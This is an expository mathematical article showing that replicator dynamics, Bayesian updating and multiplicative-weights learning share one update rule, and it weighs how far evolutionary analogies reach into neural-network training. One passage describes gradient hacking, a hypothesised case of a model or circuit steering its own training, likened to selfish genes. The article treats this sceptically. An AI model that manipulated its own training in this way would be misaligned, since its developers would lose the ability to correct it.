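# Formal equivalences between replicator dynamics, Bayesian updating and gradient-based learning

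## Background: three rules for updating shares, beliefs and weights

The replicator equation, from mathematical biology, describes how natural selection changes the make-up of a population. Types that grow faster than the population average increase their share of the population, and types that grow more slowly lose share. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, revises the probabilities of rival hypotheses after an observation. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train almost all artificial neural networks, adjusts the numbers inside a network (its weights) a little at a time to reduce the network's errors.

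Biologists, statisticians and computer scientists arrived at these rules separately. The replicator equation and Bayes' rule have the same mathematical form, and gradient descent also takes that form under certain conditions. Some writers take this as a reason to apply ideas about genes and species to the inside of a trained network. Whether they are right depends largely on what the symbols in each rule stand for.

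### Shares in a population

In a population of bacteria made up of several types, the share of type $i$, written $x_i$, is the fraction of cells that belong to that type. No share is negative, and the shares add up to one. The share $x_i$ can also be read as the probability that a cell picked at random is of type $i$, as in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017).

Fitness, when time runs in separate generations, is the factor by which a type multiplies in one step. *Fruit of Preterition*, a blog essay that applies evolutionary theory to AI, defines it as a ratio of head counts: the number of type $i$ after the step divided by the number before. With $w_i$ for that factor, the discrete replicator equation is

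$$x_i' = x_i \cdot \frac{w_i}{\bar w}.$$

Here $x_i'$ is the share after the step, and $\bar w = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_n w_n$ is the average fitness of the $n$ types, weighted by their shares.

Suppose 60 cells are of type A and 40 of type B, and that A doubles each generation while B triples. The average fitness is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. A's new share is 0.6 × 2 / 2.4 = 0.5, which matches the cell counts of 120 for each type. After another generation, A's share falls to 0.4. A's numbers have doubled twice, but its share has fallen because only relative fitness matters in the equation. Growth factors of 4 and 6 would give the same shares. The average fitness also rises from 2.4 in the first generation to 2.5 in the second, although neither type's fitness changes.

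If we calculate the $w_i$ afterwards from the head counts, the equation always holds, whatever made the cells multiply. We can use it to make predictions only when we get the fitnesses in advance from another source, such as a measured division rate. Fitness may also change with the make-up of the population, which biologists call frequency-dependent fitness. For example, unusual colouring may protect a prey animal only while few others have it, because predators have not yet learned to look for it. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) allows for this by letting each type's fitness depend on all the shares.

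When time runs continuously, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f), \qquad \bar f = \sum_k x_k f_k .$$

The left side is the rate at which the share changes. Fitness $f_i$ is now a growth rate per unit of time, whereas $w_i$ was a factor per step, so $f_i$ can be negative for a type that is dying out. Dividing both sides by $x_i$ shows that the logarithm of a type's share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) uses this form. The equation began in population biology as a way to track gene variants and behaviours across generations. Shah and Khan (2026), in *Pruning as Evolution*, credit Taylor and Jonker with bringing it into evolutionary game theory in 1978. That field studies how behaviours spread when their success depends on what others do.

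The equation leaves out much of real evolution. It multiplies each type's existing share, so a type with a share of zero stays at zero and nothing new can appear. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, stresses that the plain equation covers selection without mutation in an infinite population. In finite populations, chance also changes the shares. *Fruit of Preterition* gives a rule of thumb that selection can pick out a fitness advantage $s$ only if $s$ times the effective population size is at least one. By this rule, selection in a population with an effective size of 1,000 can't pick out an advantage smaller than 0.1%.

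### Probabilities of hypotheses

Bayes' rule concerns a set of hypotheses $H_1, \dots, H_n$, exactly one of which is true. Each has a prior probability $P(H_i)$, its probability before the new evidence $E$ comes in, and the priors sum to one. The rule is

$$P(H_i \mid E) = P(H_i) \cdot \frac{P(E \mid H_i)}{P(E)}.$$

The bar means "given". The likelihood, $P(E \mid H_i)$, is the probability of seeing this evidence if $H_i$ were true. $P(E)$ is the average of the likelihoods, weighted by the priors: $P(H_1)\,P(E \mid H_1) + \dots + P(H_n)\,P(E \mid H_n)$. The result, $P(H_i \mid E)$, is the posterior probability.

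An observer picks a coin at random from a drawer in which 80% of the coins are fair and the rest land heads 90% of the time. The observer tosses the coin and it lands heads. The probability of picking a fair coin and getting heads is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and the probability of picking a biased coin and getting heads is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the total probability of heads is 0.58. The probability that the coin is fair therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.40 / 0.58, or about 0.69. After another toss, the observer applies Bayes' rule again with 0.69 as the new prior. The likelihoods 0.5 and 0.9 need not sum to one, because each is the probability of heads under a different hypothesis.

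Harper and the statistician Cosma Shalizi each pointed out in 2009 that this formula resembles the discrete replicator equation.

### Weights in a network

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, and the connections between them. Each neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, for example one that turns negative sums into zero. The outputs feed further neurons until the network produces an answer, such as a label for a picture. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, says that networks usually have between thousands and billions of these units, and doubts that they have much in common with neurons in a brain.

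The weights are what training changes. Write $\theta$ for the full list of them and $\theta_j$ for a single one. The loss $L(\theta)$ is a number that measures how wrong the network is with those weights, usually as an average over $N$ training examples:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the error on example $i$. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating one step:

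$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta_t).$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope measures how fast the loss rises as that weight alone increases. The minus sign moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate $\eta$, a small positive number, scales the step.

With one weight and the loss $(\theta - 3)^2$, the best value is 3. At $\theta = 1$ the slope is −4, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 1.4 and brings the loss from 4 down to 2.56. A learning rate of 1.1 would throw the weight across to 5.4 and raise the loss to 5.76. Mathematicians often sidestep this trouble by studying gradient flow, the version in continuous time:

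$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta).$$

The loss never rises under gradient flow. In practice, engineers take finite steps and usually estimate the slopes from a small random batch of examples. Many also use refinements such as the Adam algorithm, which rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its slopes. A theorem about gradient flow therefore describes an idealised version of training.

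The gradient step looks unlike the other two rules. Weights can be negative, and their sum can change. The step adds an amount to each weight, whereas selection and Bayes' rule multiply, so a weight of zero can change while a share or probability of zero stays at zero. Anyone who claims that gradient descent is a form of selection has to account for these differences.

### Parts of one network and populations of networks

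A "part" of a network can be a weight, a neuron, a feature or a subnetwork. A single weight is the smallest part. A neuron is larger and includes the weights on its incoming connections. A feature is harder to define. Researchers use the word for something that the network's activity represents, such as a curved edge in a picture, and that activity may be spread over many neurons. A subnetwork is any set of neurons or weights, and researchers often call it a circuit when its members jointly carry out a recognisable computation.

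The choice affects whether shares are well defined. Neurons can be counted separately, but subnetworks overlap. A network of 1,000 weights contains $2^{1000} - 1$ non-empty sets of weights, and each weight belongs to about half of them. A subnetwork's share therefore has no definite value without a rule for dividing credit among overlapping sets.

Shah and Khan set this up by dividing a network's weights into separate groups, such as neurons, filters (small pattern-detectors that an image network slides across the picture) or attention heads (components that let a language model draw on earlier words). They multiply the weights in group $i$ by a non-negative "population mass" $p_i$, so a group drops out of the computation as its mass approaches zero. The masses must be divided by their total to give shares. An ordinary network has weights but no separate variable for the prevalence of each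 group.

The language of evolution applies almost literally to breeding a population of networks, because the networks are copied, the copies vary, and some leave more descendants than others. In *TRON* (2026), a system for evolving network designs, each individual is a complete network with its own weights and connections. The program scores the networks, lets them reproduce with mutations and chooses survivors. In ordinary generations offspring compete only within their parents' line, but at set intervals the program picks survivors from the whole species. One of its selection rules is a tournament, which keeps the highest-scoring network in a group.

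Ordinary training involves a single network. Each weight has one value at a time, and a step can change all of them together. Two versions of the same neuron never exist side by side, so one can't leave more offspring than the other. Erden nevertheless interprets gradient descent as selection, with the random starting weights as the initial variation and the patterns that reduce error as the survivors. Erden concedes that this cycle of variation and selection runs only once, because nothing in the procedure generates new variation on top of what the network has already learned. This weakens the analogy considerably, since biological evolution owes much of its power to repeating the cycle.

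*Evolution-Inspired Sample Competition for Deep Neural Network Optimization* (2026) treats the training data as the population and each example as an individual. Researchers have now applied the vocabulary of selection to whole networks, training examples, patterns of weights and groups of neurons, and fitness means something different in each case. The claim that training is a kind of natural selection therefore has little content until its author specifies what is being selected and what fitness means.

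### From genes to circuits

The equivalences matter because people already use biology to reason about the inside of trained networks. Elmore (2025), in *Genes did misalignment first*, compares gradient hacking, a hypothesised behaviour in which a model or some part of it steers its own training, with a genetic process called meiotic drive. Normally each of an organism's two copies of a gene reaches half of its eggs or sperm. A driving gene reaches more than half, for instance by releasing a poison that kills sex cells lacking the matching antidote, and it can spread even as it makes its carriers less fertile. Elmore speculates that circuits able to resist rewriting by gradient descent would resemble such selfish genes. *Fruit of Preterition* starts from the replicator equation and describes how replicators that once reproduced separately merge into one individual that retains some internal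 conflict. The stated hope is to apply this "to circuits in Claude", Anthropic's language model, though the essay leaves the mathematics of that step to later posts.

If two systems obey the same equation, whatever follows from the equation alone is true of both. Erden relies on this when citing formal equivalences to support a deep link between evolution and intelligence. But the cited results concern Bayesian inference and a model of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). For gradient descent on a large network, Erden offers only a conceptual analogy, and the cited results do not make that analogy more precise.

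If a household keeps money in several savings accounts at different fixed interest rates, each account's share of the total follows the replicator equation exactly. As with the bacteria, the average growth rate rises as the account with the highest rate comes to hold most of the money. This does not imply that the accounts inherit traits from one another, or that the one with the highest rate is selfish.

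Harper remarks that the replicator equation requires "no biological assumptions", so it applies in many fields, but finding it in a system is only weak evidence that biology is involved. Iacovacci similarly warns that the equation describes proportional growth followed by rescaling, which occurs in many systems that are not instances of Bayesian reasoning. Darwinian selection in the full sense needs heritable variation and differences in reproductive success. Thomas (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, lists microbial communities and tumours among the systems that persist and show structured behaviour without clear reproduction or lines of descent at the relevant level. The same caution about inferring Darwinian selection applies to neurons.

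Whether a conclusion about genes or species also holds for the parts of a network depends on more than the form of the equation, and the additional conditions differ by conclusion. To say that neurons compete, one only has to specify what a neuron's share measures and what sets its fitness. One neuron's gain is then another's loss because shares sum to one, but this is a weak sense of competition that also applies to savings accounts. To say that neurons evolve, one has to identify a unit of selection, an entity whose variants differ heritably in how well they reproduce, and so explain what would count as a copy of a neuron. Saying that a subnetwork is selfish requires still more. A driving gene spreads because it has a route into the next generation that bypasses the organism's welfare. Gradient descent moves every weight according to the slope of one common loss, so anyone who calls a subnetwork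 selfish has to show where a comparable route would come from.

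## Exact identities: selection, Bayes' rule and multiplicative weights

The discrete replicator equation and Bayes' rule are the same formula with different names for its terms. Both start from a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one, multiply each number by its own factor, and divide by the average factor so that the results sum to one again. The match is exact and holds for any number of types.

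### One calculation, two readings

Harper set out the correspondence as a table. Shares before selection correspond to prior probabilities, and shares after selection to posterior probabilities. Fitness corresponds to likelihood, and the population's mean fitness to $P(E)$, the overall probability of the evidence. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, reached the correspondence independently and later used it to study when Bayesian learning settles on the best available answer.

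Suppose someone picks one of three coins at random and tosses it. The coins land heads with probability 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and each has a prior probability of 1/3. The toss comes up heads. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.1, 0.167 and 0.267, which add up to 0.533. Dividing by that total gives posterior probabilities of 0.1875, 0.3125 and 0.5.

Now suppose a dish holds 100 cells of each of three bacterial strains, and 30, 50 and 80 of them survive a dose of antibiotic. The strains then make up 0.1875, 0.3125 and 0.5 of the 160 remaining cells. Each strain's fitness is its survival rate (0.3, 0.5 or 0.8), and the mean fitness is 160/300, or about 0.533, the same as the probability of heads in the coin problem. Unlike a probability, fitness can exceed one, since bacteria can also double or triple, but the new shares depend only on relative fitness.

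If a second toss of the same coin comes up tails, the likelihoods are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, and the posteriors become 0.339, 0.403 and 0.258, so the fair coin is now the most probable. A second drug with those survival rates would change the bacterial population in the same way. The two mean fitnesses, 0.533 and 0.3875, multiply to 0.207, which is both the fraction of the original cells still alive and the probability of a head followed by a tail. Statisticians call this product the model evidence and use it to compare families of hypotheses. Akyıldız suggests in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* that biologists could use it to compare mutation mechanisms, although the formula given there adds the mean fitnesses when it should multiply them.

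### Multiplicative weights

Shalizi came to the correspondence through a third rule, from computer science. In the blog post *Bayes &lt; Darwin-Wallace* (2009), Shalizi recalls a 2003 talk by Yoav Freund about combining the votes of many models, and being puzzled that a model's weight in the vote fell exponentially with the number of errors it had made. The same would happen in a very large genetic algorithm, a program that breeds candidate solutions, if it had no mutation and no mixing of parents. The next day Shalizi saw that the argument worked equally well with likelihoods in place of error counts.

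Freund and Robert Schapire had devised a method of this sort called Hedge. It belongs to the family of multiplicative weights rules, which Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, trace through machine learning, optimisation and game theory, where researchers discovered it again and again. A learner has $n$ options, such as $n$ weather forecasters whose advice it could follow. In each round the learner divides its trust among them in shares $x_i$, finds out the loss $\ell_i$ of every option, and updates the shares:

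$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\, e^{-\eta \ell_i}}{\sum_k x_k\, e^{-\eta \ell_k}}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how strongly one round's losses count. The update is the discrete replicator equation with fitness $w_i = e^{-\eta \ell_i}$. The "weights" in the method's name are the amounts of trust placed on options, not the connection weights in a neural network. A close variant uses the fitness $w_i = 1 - \eta \ell_i$ instead and is otherwise the same.

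Bayes' rule follows from taking the loss of a hypothesis to be the log loss, $-\ln P(E \mid H_i)$, as Warmuth and Kuzmin (2013) do in *A Bayesian Probability Calculus for Density Matrices*. This loss is large when the hypothesis gave a low probability to what happened. With $\eta = 1$, the factor $e^{-\ell_i}$ is the likelihood. For any other $\eta$, the factor is the likelihood raised to the power $\eta$, and statisticians call the resulting posterior "tempered".

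| Selection | Bayes' rule | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a type | Prior probability | Share of trust in an option |
| Fitness | Likelihood | $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$ |
| Mean fitness | Probability of the evidence | Average of these factors |
| Share after the step | Posterior probability | Share in the next round |

For the three coins, a head gives log losses of 1.204, 0.693 and 0.223. With $\eta = 1$ the update again gives shares of 0.1875, 0.3125 and 0.5. With $\eta = 1/2$ the factors are the square roots of the likelihoods, 0.548, 0.707 and 0.894, and the shares are about 0.255, 0.329 and 0.416. The shares move in the same direction but less far, because the learner counts the toss as half an observation, so two heads at $\eta = 1/2$ have the same effect as one head at $\eta = 1$.

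The tempered result also describes a population evolving in continuous time. Fitness is then a growth rate, so the log-likelihood takes the place of the likelihood. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (Pathiraja and Wacker, 2025) describes how a population with this fitness moves smoothly from the prior at time 0 to the posterior at time 1. At time $t$, its shares are proportional to $\text{prior} \times \text{likelihood}^t$. The shares 0.255, 0.329 and 0.416 are therefore those at $t = 1/2$.

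### What the regret bound promises

Computer scientists prize multiplicative weights for a guarantee about regret. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of whichever single option turns out best in hindsight. The proof starts from the fact that no share can exceed one. Writing $w_{i,t}$ for the fitness of option $i$ in round $t$, its share after $T$ rounds is its starting share times the product of all the ratios $w_{i,t} / \bar w_t$. Since the result is at most one,

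$$\bar w_1 \bar w_2 \cdots \bar w_T \;\ge\; x_i(0)\; w_{i,1} w_{i,2} \cdots w_{i,T}.$$

For the bacteria, this inequality means only that the whole population is at least as large as any one strain in it. Similarly, a household that splits its money equally among $n$ savings accounts ends up with at least $1/n$ of what it would have had by putting everything in the best account.

For Bayes' rule, taking logarithms of this shows that the total log loss of the averaged prediction exceeds that of the best hypothesis $i$ by at most $\ln(1/x_i(0))$, which is $\ln n$ if the priors are equal. With three coins and equal priors, the excess never goes above 1.10, regardless of the number of tosses or their outcomes.

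Other losses need one more step, because the learner's loss in a round is the average $\bar\ell_t = \sum_i x_i \ell_i$, whereas the inequality concerns the average of the exponential factors. Arora and colleagues link the two using the fact that $e^{-z} \le 1 - z + z^2$ when $z$ lies between −1 and 1. If all losses lie between −1 and 1, $\eta$ is at most 1 and the starting shares are equal, then for every option $i$

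$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar\ell_t \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_{i,t} + \eta T + \frac{\ln n}{\eta}.$$

(Their own version is slightly tighter, with average squared losses in place of $T$.) Raising the learning rate increases the middle term and decreases the last. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{\ln n / T}$ balances them and keeps the regret below $2\sqrt{T \ln n}$. With 10 options and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 303, or 0.03 per round, and the per-round bound approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

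The guarantee holds for any sequence of losses within the limits, even one picked by an opponent who can see the learner's current shares. It does not ensure that any of the options is good. If every forecaster is wrong every day, the learner is too, and its regret is zero. The learner also has to find out the loss of every option in every round, including the ones it didn't follow.

In continuous time the bound is even better. According to *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024), players who use exponential weights follow the replicator equation, and their regret stays below a constant. *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (2015), which generalises earlier work by Chastain and colleagues, treats each gene in a sexually reproducing population as a player and its variants as the player's options, so each gene also has its own regret bound, whatever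 the other genes do.

The starting share also determines how soon a good option takes over. In an example from Warmuth and Kuzmin, a hypothesis with prior 0.01 gives each observation probability 0.9, while a rival with prior 0.3 gives it 0.85. The rival starts with 30 times the weight, and the better hypothesis gains on it by a factor of only 0.9/0.85 per observation, so it needs 60 observations to overtake.

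### Most selection is not Bayesian

The title of Shalizi's post contains a less-than sign because Bayesian updating always follows the replicator equation, but most processes that follow the equation are not Bayesian updating. Shalizi calls Bayes "a very limited special case" because its fitnesses are frequency-independent. For example, the third coin lands heads with probability 0.8 however likely the observer thinks it is that this coin is in play. The likelihoods do change from toss to toss with the outcome, which Shalizi compares to selection in a fluctuating environment.

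Frequency-dependent fitness can lead to quite different behaviour. Suppose there are two types, each with a fitness of 2 minus its own share, so that being rare is an advantage. Starting from shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the fitnesses are 1.1 and 1.9, and the next shares are 0.84 and 0.16. The population eventually settles at equal shares. A Bayesian who kept receiving the same evidence would instead become almost certain of one hypothesis, unless both explained it equally well.

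Akyıldız allows the likelihood to depend on all the current shares, so each single step still has the form of Bayes' rule. But the probability of the evidence under a hypothesis would then depend on how strongly the observer already believed that hypothesis and its rivals, which is not what "likelihood" normally means. Multiplicative weights accommodates frequency dependence better, because its regret bound holds even when losses depend on the learner's shares.

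The restriction to fixed likelihoods also allows strong predictions about where selection ends up. Shalizi proves that, under certain conditions, probability concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth even when all of them are false. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average extra log loss per observation from using the hypothesis in place of the true probabilities. Suppose the tossed coin is really a fourth one that lands heads 60% of the time. The divergences of the 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 coins are then 0.192, 0.020 and 0.105. Probability therefore concentrates on the fair coin, and over a long run the probability of the 0.8 coin shrinks relative to it by about 8% per toss.

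With infinitely many hypotheses this can go wrong. Shalizi describes a hypothesis that encodes the first 13,127 observations and predicts that they will repeat forever. It fits perfectly until the repetition fails, and by then another hypothesis does the same with the first 26,254. The theorems therefore require a prior that gives such hypotheses little weight. Even then, the posterior may never settle on one hypothesis. In Shalizi's example, every hypothesis eventually loses weight to more complex ones, yet the averaged predictions still converge on the true probabilities.

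### When payoffs can serve as evidence

A further restriction on likelihoods is that the probabilities a hypothesis gives to all possible observations must sum to one. The 0.8 coin gives heads a higher probability than its rivals do, so it must give tails a lower one. Organisms have no such restriction, so one strain may survive both of two drugs better than another strain does.

In *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (October 2026), Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré work out what this means for games. They consider an agent that plans its move by simulating an opponent, with no real moves exchanged. The shares are the agent's leanings towards its actions, and the fitness of an action is its expected payoff against the simulated opponent. For the process to count as Bayesian updating, each action has to stand for a hypothesis about the opponent, and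 each payoff has to be the logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gives to the opponent's move. The same number can be added to the payoffs of all the agent's actions against a given move, because this doesn't affect the replicator equation.

Some games pass this test. If a player gets 1 for matching the opponent's move and 0 otherwise, subtracting 1.313 from every payoff turns the payoffs into the logarithms of 0.731 and 0.269. Each of the two actions then amounts to the hypothesis that the opponent will make the matching move 73.1% of the time.

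The Prisoner's Dilemma can't be recast as Bayesian updating. With the payoffs used in the paper, defecting earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. The hypothesis behind defection would therefore have to give both of the opponent's moves a higher probability than the hypothesis behind cooperation does, and the two sets of probabilities couldn't both sum to one. The same problem arises whenever one action dominates another, meaning that it never earns less and sometimes earns more. For an agent with two actions, dominance is the only obstacle. With three or more actions, a game can fail even without dominance, and almost every game fails if the agent has more actions than its opponent.

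The paper also examines a different fitness function, which replaces the opponent's probabilities with their logarithms. This version has a Bayesian interpretation in every game, but it reverses the effect of dominance, because logarithms of probabilities are negative and larger payoffs therefore count against an action. Simulated players end up cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma and defecting in the Harmony game, where cooperation is the dominant action.

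This reversal depends on a simplification in the fitness, which is the log-likelihood of a set of counts without the coefficient for the number of orders in which the counted moves could occur. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate that the reversal remains in their Prisoner's Dilemma when the coefficient is restored. But if every payoff is first raised by 20, restoring the coefficient removes the reversal in part of the range, even though raising the payoffs does not change the game. Their results show that redefining fitness can give selection a Bayesian form, but that the redefined process may favour the opposite behaviour.

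### Mutation

Adding mutation to the plain equation gives the replicator-mutator equation,

$$x_i' = \frac{1}{\bar w}\sum_j x_j\, w_j\, Q_{ji},$$

where $Q_{ji}$ is the fraction of type $j$'s offspring that turn out to be of type $i$. Selection acts as before, and then mutation moves some of each type's share to other types.

This no longer matches Bayes' rule for a fixed set of hypotheses, but Akyıldız showed that it matches Bayesian prediction in a hidden Markov model, where something that can't be observed directly changes at random between observations. Suppose that after each toss there is a 10% chance that someone swaps the coin for one of the other two, each equally likely. After one head the posteriors were 0.1875, 0.3125 and 0.5. Allowing for a swap turns them into 0.209, 0.316 and 0.475, which are the right probabilities for predicting the next toss. If 10% of each bacterial strain's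 offspring mutated into the other two strains in equal numbers, the same arithmetic would give the strains' shares. Pathiraja and Wacker prove a continuous-time version for a steady stream of noisy observations. The match becomes exact in the limit, as smoothed versions of the data approach the real, jagged record.

Iacovacci thinks the Bayesian analogy fails for mutation, because only the selection step is a Bayesian update. That seems too strong, since a Bayesian who thinks the coin may change also needs a step that corresponds to mutation. But the 10% in the coin problem is a belief about how often swaps happen, which an observer can adjust to fit the facts, whereas a mutation rate comes largely from errors in copying DNA. A population's shares will match the best possible predictions only if its mutation rates happen to match the way its environment changes.

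Akyıldız concludes from the match that evolution resembles tracking more than learning. Under mild conditions, the influence of old observations on Bayesian estimates of a changing state decays exponentially, so the present shares mostly reflect recent environments and mutations.

Iacovacci proposes replacing the Bayesian reading with one based on causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments. Each mutation is a natural experiment, with the mutant offspring as the treated patient and its parent as the control. The difference between their fitnesses is the effect of the mutation, and selection keeps the mutations whose effects are not negative. This reading centres on mutation as the source of new variation, which the Bayesian reading does not explain. Iacovacci also splits the change in mean fitness exactly into a part due to selection and a part due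 to mutation. This decomposition is a case of the Price equation.

The proposal covers only asexual organisms with a single set of genes in an unchanging environment, and it assumes that one organism's mutation doesn't alter another's fitness. That rules out frequency-dependent fitness, except as an approximation when the dependence is weak. The proposal also compares offspring with their parent, but a type gains share only if its fitness exceeds the population average, which equals the parent's fitness only when the whole population is of the parent's type. Iacovacci's derivation of how mutants' shares change starts from that case. In the antibiotic example, the mean fitness of the three strains against a second, identical dose is 0.61 after the first dose. A mutation that raised a cell's survival rate from 0.3 to 0.5 would make it clearly fitter than its parent, but the mutant type would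 still lose share.

### Finite populations

Selection and Bayesian updating both have versions that involve chance. Population geneticists use the Wright-Fisher model, which keeps the population size fixed. Each member of the next generation copies a parent drawn at random, and fitter parents are more likely to be drawn. Statisticians who can't calculate a posterior exactly often use a particle filter, which represents the probabilities with a limited number of sample hypotheses, called particles, and redraws them at random in proportion to their likelihoods. *Bayes and Darwin* (Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues, 2022) points out that the two procedures are the same algorithm.

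In this setting, the random changes that biologists call genetic drift correspond to the sampling error of the particle filter. If we redraw 12 particles, four for each coin, after one head, each new particle represents the 0.3 coin with probability 0.1875, so on average the shares equal the exact posterior. But there is an 8% chance that none of the 12 represents that coin, in which case it is lost permanently. With 120 particles, the chance is less than one in ten billion. Over many steps, even the average shares deviate slightly from the exact posterior, and the gap closes only as the number of particles grows. Selection in finite populations therefore only approximates Bayes' rule, although the two random procedures remain exactly equivalent.

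Shalizi later turned the correspondence into a practical sampling method. *Evaluating Posterior Distributions by Selectively Breeding Prior Samples* (2022) describes how to draw hypotheses from the prior and breed them according to their likelihoods to produce a sample from the posterior. The user only needs to be able to sample the prior and calculate likelihoods.

### The case for one theory of learning and evolution

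Some researchers think these matches point to a single theory. Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference*, argues that any process involving a Bayesian update is Bayesian inference by definition, and that natural selection is therefore Bayesian inference. Czégel and colleagues base their case on the number of separate matches, which cover selection, changing environments and finite populations. They suggest that the shares of types in a population optimally encode the regularities of a random environment, and write that a unified view of learning and evolution "comes in sight". *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* also matches selection among groups with Bayesian inference in layered models. Csillag, Giaffar and colleagues (2025), in *From Bayes to Darwin*, start from the particle-filter match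 and build a computer model in which Darwinian evolution emerges among small units when collectives of them are selected for their ability to make inferences.

Campbell's argument proves too much, because its definition of Bayesian inference would also cover a set of savings accounts at fixed interest rates. It also doesn't specify what the inference is about. In the dish of bacteria, 0.8 is the probability that a cell survives given that it belongs to the third strain, so the strain's share of 0.5 after the dose is the probability that a cell belongs to the third strain given that it survived. This is a valid use of Bayes' rule, but the conclusion is about the cell. Treating the shares as beliefs about the environment requires the further assumption that each type's fitness is proportional to the probability of the present environment under some hypothesis that the type represents. This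 can hold, for instance, when plant types differ in the fraction of their seeds they commit to wet or dry years. It fails when one type does better than another in every environment, as it does under dominance in games.

The stronger argument for unification is that results have moved between fields. Shalizi first found the theorems about false hypotheses by thinking of them as competing replicators, and later restated the theorems in statistical terms. Shalizi notes that all but one of the main results would also hold for multiplicative weights with other losses, provided that the average loss over time converges. Harper carried an idea in the other direction, from information theory to biology. If a population has a stable mix that rare newcomers can't upset, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between that mix and the current shares falls as the population approaches it. These transfers need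 only the shared equation and conditions that can be checked in each case.

### A fixed list of alternatives

In all three readings, the rule can only redistribute shares among alternatives present from the start. Shalizi describes the replicator equation as a model of half of Darwin and Wallace's mechanism, since it covers the persistence of some variants over others but not how variants arise. If the tossed coin really lands heads 60% of the time, the observer, whose three hypotheses don't include that value, can never learn it and will grow ever more confident that the coin is fair.

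Adding the right answer to the list doesn't help if its starting share is zero. The regret bound also gives no guarantee in that case, since $\ln(1/x_i(0))$ grows without limit as the starting share approaches zero. Mutation can revive a listed type that has died out, but only because the table of mutation rates $Q_{ji}$ already includes every type that could ever appear.

A longer list adds surprisingly little regret. A thousand on-off switches can be set in $2^{1000}$ ways, and a Bayesian who gave every setting the same prior would suffer at most 693 units more log loss than the best setting, over any number of observations. But it is hard to keep track of so many settings. Warmuth and Kuzmin mention that selection among some $10^{20}$ molecules in a test tube can carry out Bayes' rule. The switches have about $10^{301}$ settings, so almost none of the settings would have even one molecule.

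## Geometry: selection as steepest ascent

The additive steps of gradient descent and the multiplicative steps of selection solve the same small optimisation problem, except that they use different measures of distance.

### From adding to multiplying

The slopes of a loss are reliable only near the current point, so a cautious learner wants to lower the loss that the slopes predict without moving far. With slopes $g_j$ and ordinary squared distance, it chooses the new weights $\theta'$ that minimise

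$$\sum_j g_j\,\theta'_j + \frac{1}{2\eta}\sum_j (\theta'_j - \theta_j)^2 .$$

The minimum is at $\theta'_j = \theta_j - \eta g_j$, which is the gradient descent update. Mirror descent keeps the first term, the linearised loss, and allows other measures of distance in the second.

Squared distance suits shares badly, because a step can push a share below zero. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $KL(x' \,\|\, x) = \sum_i x'_i \ln(x'_i/x_i)$, is a better choice. If type $i$ has loss $\ell_i$, the average loss $\sum_i x_i\ell_i$ has slope $\ell_i$ in the direction of $x_i$, and the learner now minimises

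$$\sum_i x'_i\,\ell_i + \frac{1}{\eta}\,KL(x' \,\|\, x).$$

Let $x^*_i = x_i e^{-\eta \ell_i}/Z$ be the multiplicative-weights update, where $Z$ makes the shares sum to one. Substituting $\ln x^*_i = \ln x_i - \eta\ell_i - \ln Z$ turns the mirror-descent objective $\sum_i x'_i \ell_i + \frac{1}{\eta} KL(x' \,\|\, x)$ into $\frac{1}{\eta}\left[KL(x' \,\|\, x^*) - \ln Z\right]$. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $x'$, and the divergence is zero at $x' = x^*$ and positive everywhere else, the minimum is at $x^*$. Multiplicative weights is therefore mirror descent with Kullback-Leibler divergence as the distance. The update subtracts $\eta\ell_i$ from the logarithm of each share, then rescales the shares to sum to one.

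### The Fisher-Rao metric

For a small change $v_i$ in each share, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is close to half of

$$\sum_i \frac{v_i^2}{x_i},$$

which is the squared length of the change in the Fisher-Rao metric. In this metric a rare type has further to go: the squared length of a rise from 1% to 2% is 50 times that of a rise from 50% to 51%.

This metric has different names in different fields. Lascu, Majka and Szpruch (2024), in *A Fisher-Rao gradient flow for entropic mean-field min-max games*, credit it to the statistician C. R. Rao. Game theorists name it after Shahshahani, who used it in population genetics in 1979. Carrillo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flow*, give an older name, the spherical Hellinger metric. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009) equates Shahshahani's metric with Rao's.

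The natural gradient is the direction of steepest ascent in this metric. Suppose each type has a fixed fitness $f_i$, so that $f_i$ is the slope of mean fitness in the direction of $x_i$. The best small change maximises

$$\sum_i f_i v_i - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{v_i^2}{x_i}$$

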